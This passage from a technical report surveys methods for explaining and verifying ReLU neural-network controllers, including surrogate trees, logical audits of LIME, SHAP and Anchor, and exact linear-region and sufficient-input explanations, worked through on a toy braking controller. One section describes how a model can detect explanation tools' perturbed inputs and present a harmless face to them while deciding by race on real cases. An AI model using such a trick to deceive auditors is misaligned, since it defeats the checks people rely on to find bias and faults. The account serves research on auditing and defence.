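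The 10,000 episodes would support the collision claim just as strongly if an assessor removed the trees from the safety case. A type of failure that never occurred in those episodes could still occur in up to 0.03% of episodes, and the researchers acknowledge that clustered or deliberately awkward starting positions could give different results. The trees are more useful for deciding where to test. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the 8 to 15 nodes leading to collision-prone decisions, which a person can read. The auditors could then run the networks in those situations.

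### Checking explanations by logic

If researchers can write a model down as logical constraints, they can check an explanation against every possible input instead of a sample. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for LIME and for Anchor, which gives its explanations as if-then rules. They tested both on boosted trees, classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They read each explanation as a claim that the listed feature values are enough to fix the prediction, then used a solver to search for an input with those values and a different prediction. In a dataset of animals, for example, Anchor's explanation for classifying a pit viper as a reptile was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. According to the dataset, a toad has none of these either, but the model classifies it as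 an amphibian.

An audit like this counts a rule as wrong whether it has one exception or a million. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, by Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, estimates how many exceptions there are. It uses small binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, because a Boolean formula can represent such a network exactly. Anchor estimates each rule's precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. Its estimates averaged more than 0.99. The paper compares them with an approximate count over all matching inputs, for 300 rules per dataset.

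| Dataset | LIME explanations with an exception (boosted trees) | Anchor rules with an exception (boosted trees) | Average error in Anchor's reported precision (binarized networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 0.34 |
| Loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.13 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | not tested |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | not tested |

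An error of 0.34 means that many of the exceptions were not rare. The errors fell to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.21 for the first three datasets when Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs fairly close to the original one. Their count gives every combination of feature values equal weight, whereas Anchor's samples follow the training data more closely. This difference probably explains part of the gap. If so, a rule's precision depends on the distribution of inputs, just as a surrogate's fidelity does.

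The audits are somewhat unfair to the heuristic methods. LIME does not guarantee that its top features are sufficient to fix a prediction, and the solver may find exceptions that could never occur, such as a husband recorded as female. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes a later audit on 62 datasets that used background knowledge about which combinations of feature values are possible. For most datasets, more than 80% of SHAP's explanations were correct, more than 60% of Anchor's and more than 40% of LIME's. These figures are much better, but a safety engineer would be unlikely to accept a component that was wrong one time in five.

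Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, found ordinary errors even in a very simple setting. In *Explainability in machine learning*, they generated data from a known linear formula and checked whether SHAP, LIME and two other methods ranked the features in the right order. When the features were independent, agreement was close to perfect. When they were mildly correlated, at around 0.2 for a typical pair, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect. However, they compared the rankings with the formula, not with the fitted models, so some explanations may have correctly described a model that had learned to use one feature as a stand-in for another correlated with it.

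### Deceiving LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the unrealistic inputs that LIME and Kernel SHAP feed to a model, and used them to hide a racist classifier. They trained a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones, and then built a combined model:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

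Here $f$ decides by race alone and $\psi$ uses only a harmless feature. On real defendants in the COMPAS dataset, the combined model built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as $f$, yet LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important for every defendant in the test set. The attack was less effective against SHAP, where it displaced race from the top rank for 84% of defendants and the combined model matched $f$ on only 91% of real cases.

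*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tried combinations of LIME and SHAP as a defence. Some combinations detected the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. An attacker who knew about the defence could presumably adapt to it, so the result justifies more caution with a supplier's explanations but does not solve the problem.

The experiment also shows that a model's behaviour on altered inputs can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. The makers of a docking controller have little reason to deceive anybody, but the same mismatch could arise by accident, because training doesn't select for sensible behaviour in states that the ship can't reach.

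### Limits that better software cannot remove

One might hope that these are faults of particular programs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the problem remains even if the software computes its values perfectly. Their theorem covers methods whose values add up to the difference between the output and its average, and which treat each feature separately when the model does. SHAP is one of them, and LIME is not. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways the model might behave near an input, such as a score that rises with the gap and one that falls. The theorem says that for any test based on the SHAP value alone,

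$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising the other. Tossing a coin does equally well.

The proof offsets one change in the model with a second change elsewhere. The notch in the braking controller moved the SHAP value at 30 m by 0.04. An equally small upward bump at 10 m, where the score is already well above zero, would cancel that shift without affecting any decision. The faulty controller would then have the same SHAP value at 30 m as a sound one. ReLU networks are flexible enough for such adjustments, so the theorem applies to them.

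A worst-case theorem might not matter much for networks that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They then used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method tested did better on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, many times. For the braking controller, that would mean asking whether it brakes at every gap below 50 m and testing those gaps. This is likely to be more productive than studying its SHAP values.

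The newest result, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, covers gradients, SHAP values and Anchor rules. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. They proved that all three kinds of explanation are uninformative when the model may be arbitrarily complex, and that combining any finite number of them does not help. For Anchor rules, they proved the second claim only for rules that do not overlap. The explanations become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple, for instance a tree of limited depth.

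Anchor rules are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees if their precision is exactly 1. The rule "If the gap is below 50 m, the car brakes" has a precision of 99.9%, so it doesn't guarantee that the car brakes at any particular gap. A narrower rule, "If the gap is between 20.2 and 50 m, the car brakes", has no exceptions and therefore guarantees braking at every gap in that range. Counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would have led to a different decision, are also informative if they give the closest such input, but not if they give whichever one a heuristic search found. Starting from 30 m, a search that tried larger gaps would find that the car stops braking at 50 m. The closest change is at 20.125 m, so a method guaranteed to find it would have exposed the fault.

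Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard and leave probabilistic evidence to future work, although a user who sees many explanations may learn what the model probably does, as a tester does from samples. They still consider local explanations useful for debugging and exploring data. Four hidden units were enough to conceal the braking controller's fault, so the problem does not depend on real networks being arbitrarily complex.

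An outsider can't easily check local explanations either. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only random inputs, the model's decisions and the explanations for them. To test whether an explanation holds in the region it describes, the auditor needs several samples from that region. Only about one sample in 2,000 would land in a region the size of the braking fault. When the model has many input variables, the regions are often exponentially small, and the researchers conclude that the auditor then needs more access to the model, such as its weights.

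### Searching for the fault directly

Adversarial search is probably the best reply to the objection that random tests are unlikely to find rare faults. It starts from some input and repeatedly changes it to bring the model closer to a failure. Suppose a search on the braking controller starts from a random gap below 50 m and moves in 5 cm steps in whichever direction lowers the score. Any search that starts below 20 m moves up to the notch and ends in the strip. About two in five searches start there, so five searches have about a 92% chance of finding the fault.

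The searches that start above 20.2 m all move away from the fault and stop at 50 m, where the controller is supposed to stop braking. Those that start below the notch succeed only because the score happens to fall towards it. Outside the 20 cm between 20 and 20.2 m, the score is the same as it would be without the fault, so queries there cannot reveal it. If a deeper notch had been at the very bottom of the range, nearly every search would have moved away from it.

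Rare-event simulation also depends on good guesses. In importance sampling, for example, testers draw more inputs from where they expect failures and reweight the results to estimate the true failure rate. Testers who suspect trouble at gaps of around 20 m can find this fault in a few dozen queries, but those who concentrate on gaps below 5 m may take far longer than they would with uniform samples.

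A search that finds a failure is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on that input and watch it fail. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, and an assessor would want to know which inputs the search covered. The solver that Ignatiev and colleagues used avoids this weakness because it either returns an exception or proves that none exists. It took an average of 0.05 to 1.33 seconds per explanation, but it needs the full model and is therefore an exact method. ESA describes another way to cover the inputs between samples, using polynomials with rigorous error limits to enclose whole sets of trajectories.

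### Deploying the surrogate

Another reply is to replace the network with the surrogate, so that the surrogate's fidelity to the network no longer matters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg remark in passing that if a simple explanation covered every input, one could use it instead of the model. This is clearly right for the braking controller, because "Brake below 50 m" is easier to read than the network, takes almost no computation and doesn't have the fault.

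VIPER was designed to replace the network with a tree, and on easy tasks such as cart-pole there seems to be little reason to keep the network. On harder tasks the tree may perform worse, as the half-cheetah trees did. The drone study doesn't establish whether its trees would. Its tree-based model captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, against 48.2% for the networks, but that model adds randomness that a deployed tree wouldn't have, and Farooq and Iqbal do not report using the trees themselves to fly the drones.

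A surrogate can also have its own faults, as the tree for simplified Pong did, so engineers still have to verify it. A reviewer cannot approve a tree with 1,800 nodes per drone by reading it.

Some developers might prefer to keep the network and use the surrogate's action wherever the two disagree. If the controller picks from a fixed list of actions, this is the same as deploying the surrogate alone, because the surrogate's action is always the one taken. For the car, it is more useful to brake whenever either the network or the surrogate would. This removes the fault at 20.1 m and keeps any extra caution the network has learned. It works because braking is usually the safe choice, but a ship drifting towards a quay has no equally obvious default.

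## Exact explanations from the linear regions of a network

Anyone who has the braking controller's weights can find its fault with a few lines of algebra, without sampling. They divide the range of gaps into linear regions, where the network computes one linear function per region, and then solve for the points in each region where the decision changes.

### From an activation pattern to a region

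The activation pattern of an input records which hidden units are on and which are off. It is convenient to write it as a string of ones and zeros, so that 1110 means that only the last of four units is off. For each hidden layer $i$, let $\Lambda^{(i)}$ be the matrix with that layer's ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by this matrix keeps the values of the units that are on and sets the rest to zero, which is exactly what the ReLU does for any input with this pattern. The values that enter the ReLUs of layer $i$ are therefore a linear function of the input, $A^{(i)}x + d^{(i)}$, where

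$$A^{(1)} = W^{(1)}, \qquad d^{(1)} = b^{(1)},$$

$$A^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\Lambda^{(i-1)}A^{(i-1)}, \qquad d^{(i)} = W^{(i)}\Lambda^{(i-1)}d^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}.$$

At the last layer this gives the network's output, $f(x) = A^{(L)}x + d^{(L)}$.

The formula holds only for inputs with the same pattern. Each hidden unit $j$ in layer $i$ contributes one inequality to the description of those inputs:

$$A^{(i)}_j x + d^{(i)}_j \ge 0 \ \text{ if the unit is on}, \qquad A^{(i)}_j x + d^{(i)}_j \le 0 \ \text{ if it is off}.$$

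The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form the linear region, a convex shape with flat faces. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) give an equivalent derivation and explain why the inequalities need not be strict. On the boundary, a unit outputs zero whether it counts as on or off, so the formulas on the two sides agree there.

In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's toy network, all four hidden units are on at the input $(1, 0)$, and the inequalities are

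$$x_1 + x_2 \ge 0, \quad x_1 - x_2 \ge 0, \quad 4x_1 - 2x_2 \ge 0, \quad x_1 - 3x_2 \ge 0.$$

The middle two conditions follow from the other two, so the region is the wedge worked out earlier. Four hidden units allow 16 patterns, but only five of them have a region in this network. For example, no input produces the pattern 0010, because the third unit is a weighted sum of the first two and can't be positive when both are zero.

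### Listing every region

Vincent and Schwager's algorithm lists the regions by stepping from each one to its neighbours:

1. Run the network on a starting input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern and remove the redundant ones. Each inequality that remains is a face of the region.
3. For each face, work out the pattern on the other side.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new pattern until there are none left.

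A chain of neighbours connects any two regions, so the list is complete when the algorithm stops.

To test whether an inequality $a_k^{\top}x \le c_k$ is redundant, the algorithm solves a linear program that maximizes $a_k^{\top}x$ subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is no greater than $c_k$, the inequality is redundant. The algorithm removes duplicate inequalities before running this test, because each copy makes the other redundant and both could otherwise be deleted.

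At a gap of 30 m, all four hidden units of the braking controller are on. The inequalities require the gap to be at least 0, 20, 20.1 and 20.2 m, and only the last defines a face of the linear region. Crossing that face switches the fourth unit off, and two more crossings reach the remaining regions.

| Pattern | Gap | Score | Score reaches zero at | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0 to 20 m | $50 - x$ | 50 m, outside the region | Brakes throughout |
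| 1100 | 20 to 20.1 m | $8050 - 401x$ | 20.075 m | Brakes only below 20.075 m |
| 1110 | 20.1 to 20.2 m | $399x - 8030$ | 20.125 m | Brakes only above 20.125 m |
| 1111 | 20.2 to 100 m | $50 - x$ | 50 m | Brakes only below 50 m |

The score is linear in each region, so it changes sign there at most once. Four equations therefore determine the decision at every gap from 0 to 100 m and give an exact global explanation. The car brakes below 50 m, except between about 20.075 and 20.125 m.

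An engineer who only wants to know whether a fault exists can stop searching at the first one. Vincent and Schwager checked a safety property of four networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In two of the networks, the algorithm found a violation in about 0.01 seconds. The other two satisfied the property, so the algorithm had to search all the relevant regions and took roughly twice as long as the fastest earlier exact method.

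Step 3 is harder than it looks because crossing one face can switch several units. In the toy network, the second, third and fourth units are on at $(-1, -1.1)$, but all four units are off at $(-1, -0.9)$, just across a face. The third and fourth units depend on the second, so they switch off with it. Vincent and Schwager proved a theorem that identifies which units can switch at a given face, and their algorithm uses it to find the right neighbour.

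### Why the network chose an action

An operator usually asks about one decision, for which a complete list of regions is more than necessary. The York researchers, Woods and colleagues, have an algorithm that answers "Why did the network do this?" from a single region:

1. Run the network on the input and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down one inequality for each hidden unit.
3. For every other action, add an inequality that requires the chosen action's output to be higher.
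4. Remove the redundant inequalities by linear programming and return the rest.

The York paper states the inequalities in step 3 in terms of the outputs after a final function, usually softmax, that turns them into probabilities. Softmax is not linear, but Dethise and Canini (2024) point out in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* that it never changes the order of the outputs, so one can compare the values that go into it instead.

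The braking controller has a single score, so the only extra inequality in step 3 is that the score is above zero. For a gap of 30 m, the algorithm outputs the explanation that the car brakes because the gap is between 20.2 and 50 m. This rule has no exceptions, but it does not determine whether the car brakes at 20.1 m.

For a gap of 10 m, the algorithm's explanation for braking is that the gap is between 0 and 20 m. The car still brakes at 20.05 m, though a reader could easily think that braking stops at 20 m. The limit comes from a hidden unit that switches on at 20 m without changing the decision. The algorithm doesn't merge neighbouring regions that lead to the same action, so the ranges it gives can end well short of where the decision changes.

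Woods and colleagues call these explanations "minimally complete", meaning that they contain everything needed and nothing more. This is true only relative to the region. In the toy network, the first output is never lower than the second, so a network that chooses the action with the higher output can always choose the first action. The shortest true explanation of its choice at $(1, 0)$ therefore has no conditions. The algorithm instead returns $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 \ge 3x_2$, which describe the region exactly but have no bearing on the choice.

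Merging regions would remove some of these irrelevant limits. Vincent and Schwager do this in an example with a taxiing aircraft, combining regions into as few convex pieces as possible. But the merged set may not be convex, and then no single list of inequalities describes it.

### Why the network did not choose another action

The second York algorithm explains why the network did not choose a given alternative action. It first checks whether the alternative has the highest output at any point in the current region. If so, it returns the inequality that compares the two outputs. Otherwise it flips each unit in the activation pattern in turn and checks the resulting region, then tries every pair of flips, every set of three, and so on, until it finds a region that allows the alternative. It then returns the flipped units' inequalities.

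Suppose an operator asks why the car braked at a gap of 30 m. The region from 20.2 to 100 m also contains gaps above 50 m, where the car doesn't brake, so the algorithm stops immediately and returns the explanation that $50 - x$ is above zero. This explanation is correct, but 20.125 m is closer to 30 m than 50 m is, and the algorithm misses the fault because it never searches the region that contains 20.125 m.

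At 10 m the algorithm does find the fault. The car brakes throughout the region from 0 to 20 m, so the algorithm starts flipping units. Switching the second unit on leads to the region from 20 to 20.1 m, which contains part of the fault. The algorithm then returns the condition that the gap is not above 20 m. This is a useful clue but an incomplete reason, because the car still brakes at 20.05 m. To see where the braking stops, the reader also needs the inequality for the score in the new region.

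The number of flipped units is also a poor measure of distance because neighbouring regions can differ in more than one unit. Woods and colleagues state that neighbours differ in exactly one, but Vincent and Schwager's theorem contradicts this, and the two toy regions that share a face but differ in three units are a counterexample. The York search would still reach such a neighbour, but only after trying every single flip and every pair, which is up to 320,400 patterns for the docking network's 800 hidden units. Vincent and Schwager's method reaches the same region directly by stepping across the shared face.

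The printed algorithm also never stops if the network never takes the alternative action. In the toy network, it would search for the second action forever. An implementation should stop when it runs out of patterns and report that the action never occurs. That could be the most valuable result in a safety case ("the controller never commands full thrust"), but establishing it requires searching every region.

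Woods and colleagues have released their code but report no experiments or user study, so it is unclear how long the explanations would be for a real controller or whether an operator could use them. They acknowledge that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying" because they contain many complicated inequalities, and they call for feedback from users and regulators, such as those in the maritime sector.

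### The nearest input with a different decision

*PICE* (Villani, Albini and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual because it examines every region. The algorithm first lists the regions, using a search that skips groups of impossible patterns. For example, if no input can set the first three units of a layer to 0, 1 and 1, it skips every longer pattern that begins that way. It then cuts each region wherever the decision changes, so that each piece has one decision. Finally, it computes the point closest to the original input in each piece with a different decision, and returns the closest of these points.

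The braking controller does not brake on three pieces, which cover 20.075 to 20.1 m, 20.1 to 20.125 m, and 50 m upwards. For a gap of 30 m, the closest point in these pieces is 20.125 m, which exposes the fault that the York algorithm missed, but for a gap of 40 m it is 50 m. An engineer who asked only about gaps between about 35 and 50 m would get the correct nearest counterfactual every time and never learn of the fault.

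With several inputs, which point is nearest also depends on how the engineer scales them, because there is no natural way to equate a metre of distance with some number of degrees of heading. Some inputs can also take only certain values. The docking network's collision flag must be 0 or 1, for example, but at the nearest point it might be 0.3. Villani and colleagues round categorical inputs after finding the nearest point, but the rounded point may not be the nearest valid one. It seems safer to hold the flag fixed and search over the other inputs, which a variant of their method allows.

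The approximate version, PICE (Fast), samples points around the input and examines only the regions they land in. This is better than plain testing because one sample anywhere in a region is enough to determine everything the network does there. For example, a sample at 20.18 m, where the car brakes normally, uncovers the missing command at 20.1 m. With 1,000 gaps drawn uniformly, the chance that at least one lands in either of the two faulty regions is about 86%, compared with about 40% for the faulty strip itself.

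Villani and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability that uniform samples reach every region. The bound depends on the volume of the smallest region, which an assessor would rarely know without listing all the regions.

The tests used networks with three layers of seven units. The exact version took about a minute per query on an income dataset and 42 seconds on a loan dataset, while the fast version took less than a second. But the fast version's counterfactuals were much worse. On the income data, they were on average about eight times as far from the original input as the exact ones, and on the loan data they were more than 300 times as far. Even an older search method with no guarantee found much closer points on the loan data than the fast version did.

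Another variant examines only regions that contain recorded data, and it matched the exact version's average distances on both datasets in about half a second. It is attractive for explaining loan decisions, but for a safety engineer it has the same weakness as a surrogate. If no recorded gap lies between 20 and 20.2 m, the variant skips both regions that contain the fault.

A solver can also find exact counterfactuals without listing regions. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) encodes a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which each hidden unit has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and uses a solver to check whether any allowed input changes the decision. The solver searches over patterns and inputs together and can rule out many patterns at once. The researchers obtained all 3,755 explanations they sought, and counterfactuals took 0.31 seconds on average. The solver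 counts a decision as changed only if another output wins by at least 0.0001, so the guarantee doesn't cover smaller margins. The researchers also ran each input the solver returned through the original network. This check detects returned inputs that don't change the network's decision, but it can't detect changes the solver missed.

### Trees that equal the network

The trees in the earlier sections learned from a network's recorded decisions. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, instead construct a tree from the weights. At each node, starting from the top, they apply the first rule that fits:

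1. If some hidden unit can be on for some inputs that reach this node and off for others, split on that unit.
2. If no unit can still vary but more than one action can have the highest output, split on a comparison of two outputs.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf and label it with the action.

Linear programs check the conditions, so at least one input can reach each branch of the tree. Chang and colleagues proved that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input. Unlike a proof about a VIPER tree, a proof about this tree therefore also holds for the network, which can stay in service as the controller.

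For the braking controller, the rules give a tree with seven leaves. Its splits are at 20, 20.1 and 20.2 m, where hidden units switch, and at 20.075, 20.125 and 50 m, where the decision changes. Only the second three matter for braking, so merging leaves with the same decision would reduce the seven leaves to four intervals. The researchers' worked example also has more leaves than it needs. Its tree has three, but the network chooses one action when an input is at most 0.001 and another when it is higher, so a single test would be enough.

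Chang and colleagues built their trees mainly to speed up verification. A solver reasoning about a network needs a variable for every hidden unit, while each split in the tree is an inequality in the inputs alone. For small networks, using the tree made verification up to 21 times faster on the mountain-car task and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, and each transformation took under a minute. These speedups relied on a method that follows the system a step or two at a time and approximates the set of states it can reach. Checking a whole run in one query was much harder. For a mountain-car network with a single hidden unit, this took more than 60,000 seconds for runs of over 38 steps, and using the tree only raised that limit to 64 steps.

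*Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* (Logemann and Veith, 2024) builds similar trees for controllers with continuous outputs. Logemann and Veith trained a network to read the voltages at ten points in a simulated power grid and set the active and reactive power of a solar installation. The exact tree had only two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell in one of them. In nearly every simulated situation, the network was therefore equivalent to a pair of linear formulas followed by a fixed final conversion. An engineer can read those formulas in full. It would be hard to justify this description of the network from a surrogate.

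People can read too much into a formula even when its weights are exact. Logemann and Veith interpret the weights for reactive power as a sign that the network had learned to identify the installation's own connection point, because the voltage there has the largest weight, 0.019. This interpretation is uncertain because two other points have weights of 0.018 and the voltages rise and fall almost together.

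They also draw the regions as a graph, linking neighbouring regions, to reveal abrupt changes in control. The strength of a link depends on the angle between the two linear functions' coefficients, including the constant term, and ignores whether they point the same way or in opposite directions. This measure would miss the notch in the braking controller's score. The score's slope goes from −1 to −401 to 399 and back to −1, but the constants are so much larger than the slopes that the measured change at each boundary is below 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing only the slopes would show the notch.

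### Faces, corners and boxes

One can describe a region by its faces, which are the inequalities, or by its corners. If both inputs of the toy network lie between −1 and 1, the wedge around $(1, 0)$ becomes a triangle. Its faces are $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 \ge 3x_2$ and $x_1 \le 1$, and its corners are $(0, 0)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1/3)$. Both descriptions are exact. The faces make it easy to check whether an input is in the region, by testing each inequality, and they show which hidden units limit the region. The corners show more clearly where the region is.

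Woods and colleagues suggest using the corners to state the lowest and highest value of each input. These ranges are easier to read, but they make the explanation approximate. For the triangle, the ranges are 0 to 1 for $x_1$ and −1 to 1/3 for $x_2$, and half of the rectangle they define lies outside the triangle. The input $(0.1, 0.3)$ is within both ranges but outside the triangle, and the triangle's formula gives a first output of −0.2 there instead of the true value of 0.4.

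They also claim, incorrectly, that a region with $D$ inputs has at most $2^D$ corners, whatever the size of the network. A box has $2^D$ corners, but a region with two inputs can be a hexagon, which has six, and larger networks can produce regions with more. Even a box has 512 corners when there are nine inputs, so listing the corners is practical only for controllers with very few inputs.

Logemann and Veith use ranges but keep the explanation exact by finding the largest box that fits inside the region. For the triangle, this is the box with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 1/6. The formula is true of every input in the box, but the box covers only half of the triangle. In one of their own examples, the box covers 59% of the region. A safety case that quotes such a box makes a true statement about fewer inputs, which seems better than making a statement about more inputs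 that is false for some of them.

Another way to make regions readable is to hold most inputs fixed. Dethise and Canini did this for Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 inputs at their average values and mapped the exact regions for the other two, connection speed and the amount of video already stored. The map showed that the network moves directly from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never chooses the available setting of 1,200. They suggest using such maps to look for "enclaved" regions, where the output differs from the output in the surrounding regions. The braking fault is one such region. But a map is exact only for the chosen values of the fixed inputs, and an enclave could appear at other values.

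The two researchers also trained a network to reproduce a known function in which some inputs are irrelevant in certain areas. In several regions the exact formula gave an irrelevant input more weight than a relevant one, which accurately reflected a fault in what the network had learned.

### Other architectures

The derivation requires every step of the network to be piecewise linear, but the layers don't have to be plain ReLU layers. The leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative values by a small number such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so $\Lambda^{(i)}$ contains 0.01 instead of 0 for a unit that is off. Convolution, which applies the same weights to successive parts of an image or signal, is already linear. Woods and colleagues leave both leaky ReLU and convolution to future work, but Dethise and Canini's method handles them, and Pensieve has a convolutional layer.

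Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, extends exact trees to max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, and to residual connections, which add the values of an earlier layer to those of a later one. Max pooling requires extra inequalities to specify which value is largest. Schlüter discusses recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, only as future work. One can unroll such a network for a fixed number of steps and analyse the result as a deeper network.

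*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) builds the linear formula from a chosen subset of the hidden units to make the explanation clearer. Different subsets give different explanations of the same output. If the formula leaves out a unit that contributes to the output, it may not equal the network's function, so an assessor shouldn't assume such an explanation is exact just because it comes from the weights.

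The docking network needs one adjustment because it has continuous outputs and a final squashing step. Instead of comparing actions, an engineer can ask when a thruster command exceeds a threshold. If the squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent, a command is above 0.5 exactly when the value before squashing is above about 0.55, which is a linear inequality within each region. This works because the squashing comes last and preserves the order of values. If the hidden units used a smooth curve, the network would generally have no linear regions to list, and an engineer who approximated the curve with straight pieces would again be explaining an approximate copy of the network.

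## Exact explanations as sets of sufficient inputs

Explanations from linear regions consist of inequalities, each of which can involve every controller input. A sufficient-input explanation is easier to read because it is only a list of inputs. As long as those inputs keep their current values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. The usual term for this in the literature is "abductive explanation".

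### The definition and its dual

Let $v$ be the current input, $N(v) = c$ the network's decision, $F$ the set of input features and $D$ the set of inputs under consideration. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, define an explanation as a set $E \subseteq F$ for which

$$\forall x \in D:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \ \text{ for all } i \in E\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = c.$$

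The set of all features always meets this condition, so researchers look for smaller sets. An explanation is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

Consider an invented robot with three yes-or-no inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the target lies to the left, $x_2$ is 1 if the left side is clear, and $x_3$ is 1 if there is an obstacle on the right. The robot turns left if

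$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 1 > 0.$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$ the score is 4, so the controller turns left. Of the eight possible inputs, the four with $x_3 = 1$ all score at least 2, and $(1,1,0)$ scores 1. The other three score −1. So $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ are both explanations. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is enough alone, so both are minimal, but only $\{x_3\}$ is minimum.

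The dual question is which features could alter the decision if they changed. A set $C$ is contrastive if some input differs from $v$ only in features from $C$ and gets a different decision:

$$\exists x \in D:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \ \text{ for all } i \notin C\bigr) \;\wedge\; N(x) \ne c.$$

No change to a single feature stops the robot from turning left at $(1,1,1)$. The smallest contrastive sets are $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Every explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive set, because otherwise one could change the decision while holding the whole explanation fixed. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive set is an explanation, so $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ are both explanations.

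A program can find a minimum explanation by collecting contrastive sets and computing the smallest set of features that overlaps with each of them. Bassan and colleagues note that this is often faster than searching for the explanation directly. Finding a minimum explanation is still far harder in general than finding a minimal one, although *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes an exception for networks that add up a separate function of each input.

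### Deleting inputs one at a time

A single verification query can check any candidate, as Ignatiev and colleagues did for the explanations from LIME and Anchor. The verification tool searches for an input that matches the candidate's values but leads to a different decision. If there is none, the candidate is an explanation. For $\{x_3\}$, the tool searches for an input with $x_3 = 1$ and a score of 0 or less. The first term contributes 3, so the score is at least 2 and no such input exists. For $\{x_1\}$, the tool would return the counterexample $(1,0,0)$.

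The usual way to find a minimal explanation is greedy deletion. The algorithm starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, using one query per feature to check whether the decision can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that feature again; otherwise, the feature stays free. The table shows two runs for the robot.

| Order | Feature to free | Features still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
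|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $x_1$ | $x_2, x_3$ | No | Free $x_1$ |
| | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | No | Free $x_2$ |
| | $x_3$ | none | Yes, at $(0,0,0)$ | Keep $x_3$ |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1, x_2$ | No | Free $x_3$ |
| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Yes, at $(0,1,0)$ | Keep $x_1$ |
| | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | Yes, at $(1,0,0)$ | Keep $x_2$ |

The first order gives the minimum explanation, and the second gives one twice as large. The algorithm needs only one pass in either case, because freeing more features only adds inputs to the query. A feature it had to keep earlier therefore can't become free later.

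### A small box or the whole operating domain

If the free pixels of an image could take any value, the guarantee would have to cover pictures of pure noise, which might require fixing most of the image. Researchers therefore usually let each free feature change by at most some amount $\varepsilon$, which restricts $D$ to a small box around the input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), for example, includes this limit in its definition. The guarantee is then exact but local, since it covers every input in the box that matches the fixed values and none outside it.

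The choice of $\varepsilon$ can determine whether an assessor learns of a fault. The braking controller's only input is the gap, and it wrongly stops braking at gaps between about 20.075 and 20.125 m. At a gap of 30 m with $\varepsilon$ set to 5 m, the car brakes throughout the box, so the explanation is the empty set. With $\varepsilon$ set to 10 m, the box runs from 20 to 40 m and includes the fault. The explanation is now the gap, which is hardly informative, but the query used to test whether the gap could be freed must have returned a point inside the faulty strip. If the box covered the whole range from 0 to 100 m, the query could instead return 70 m, where the car is right not to brake, and the assessor might not notice the fault.

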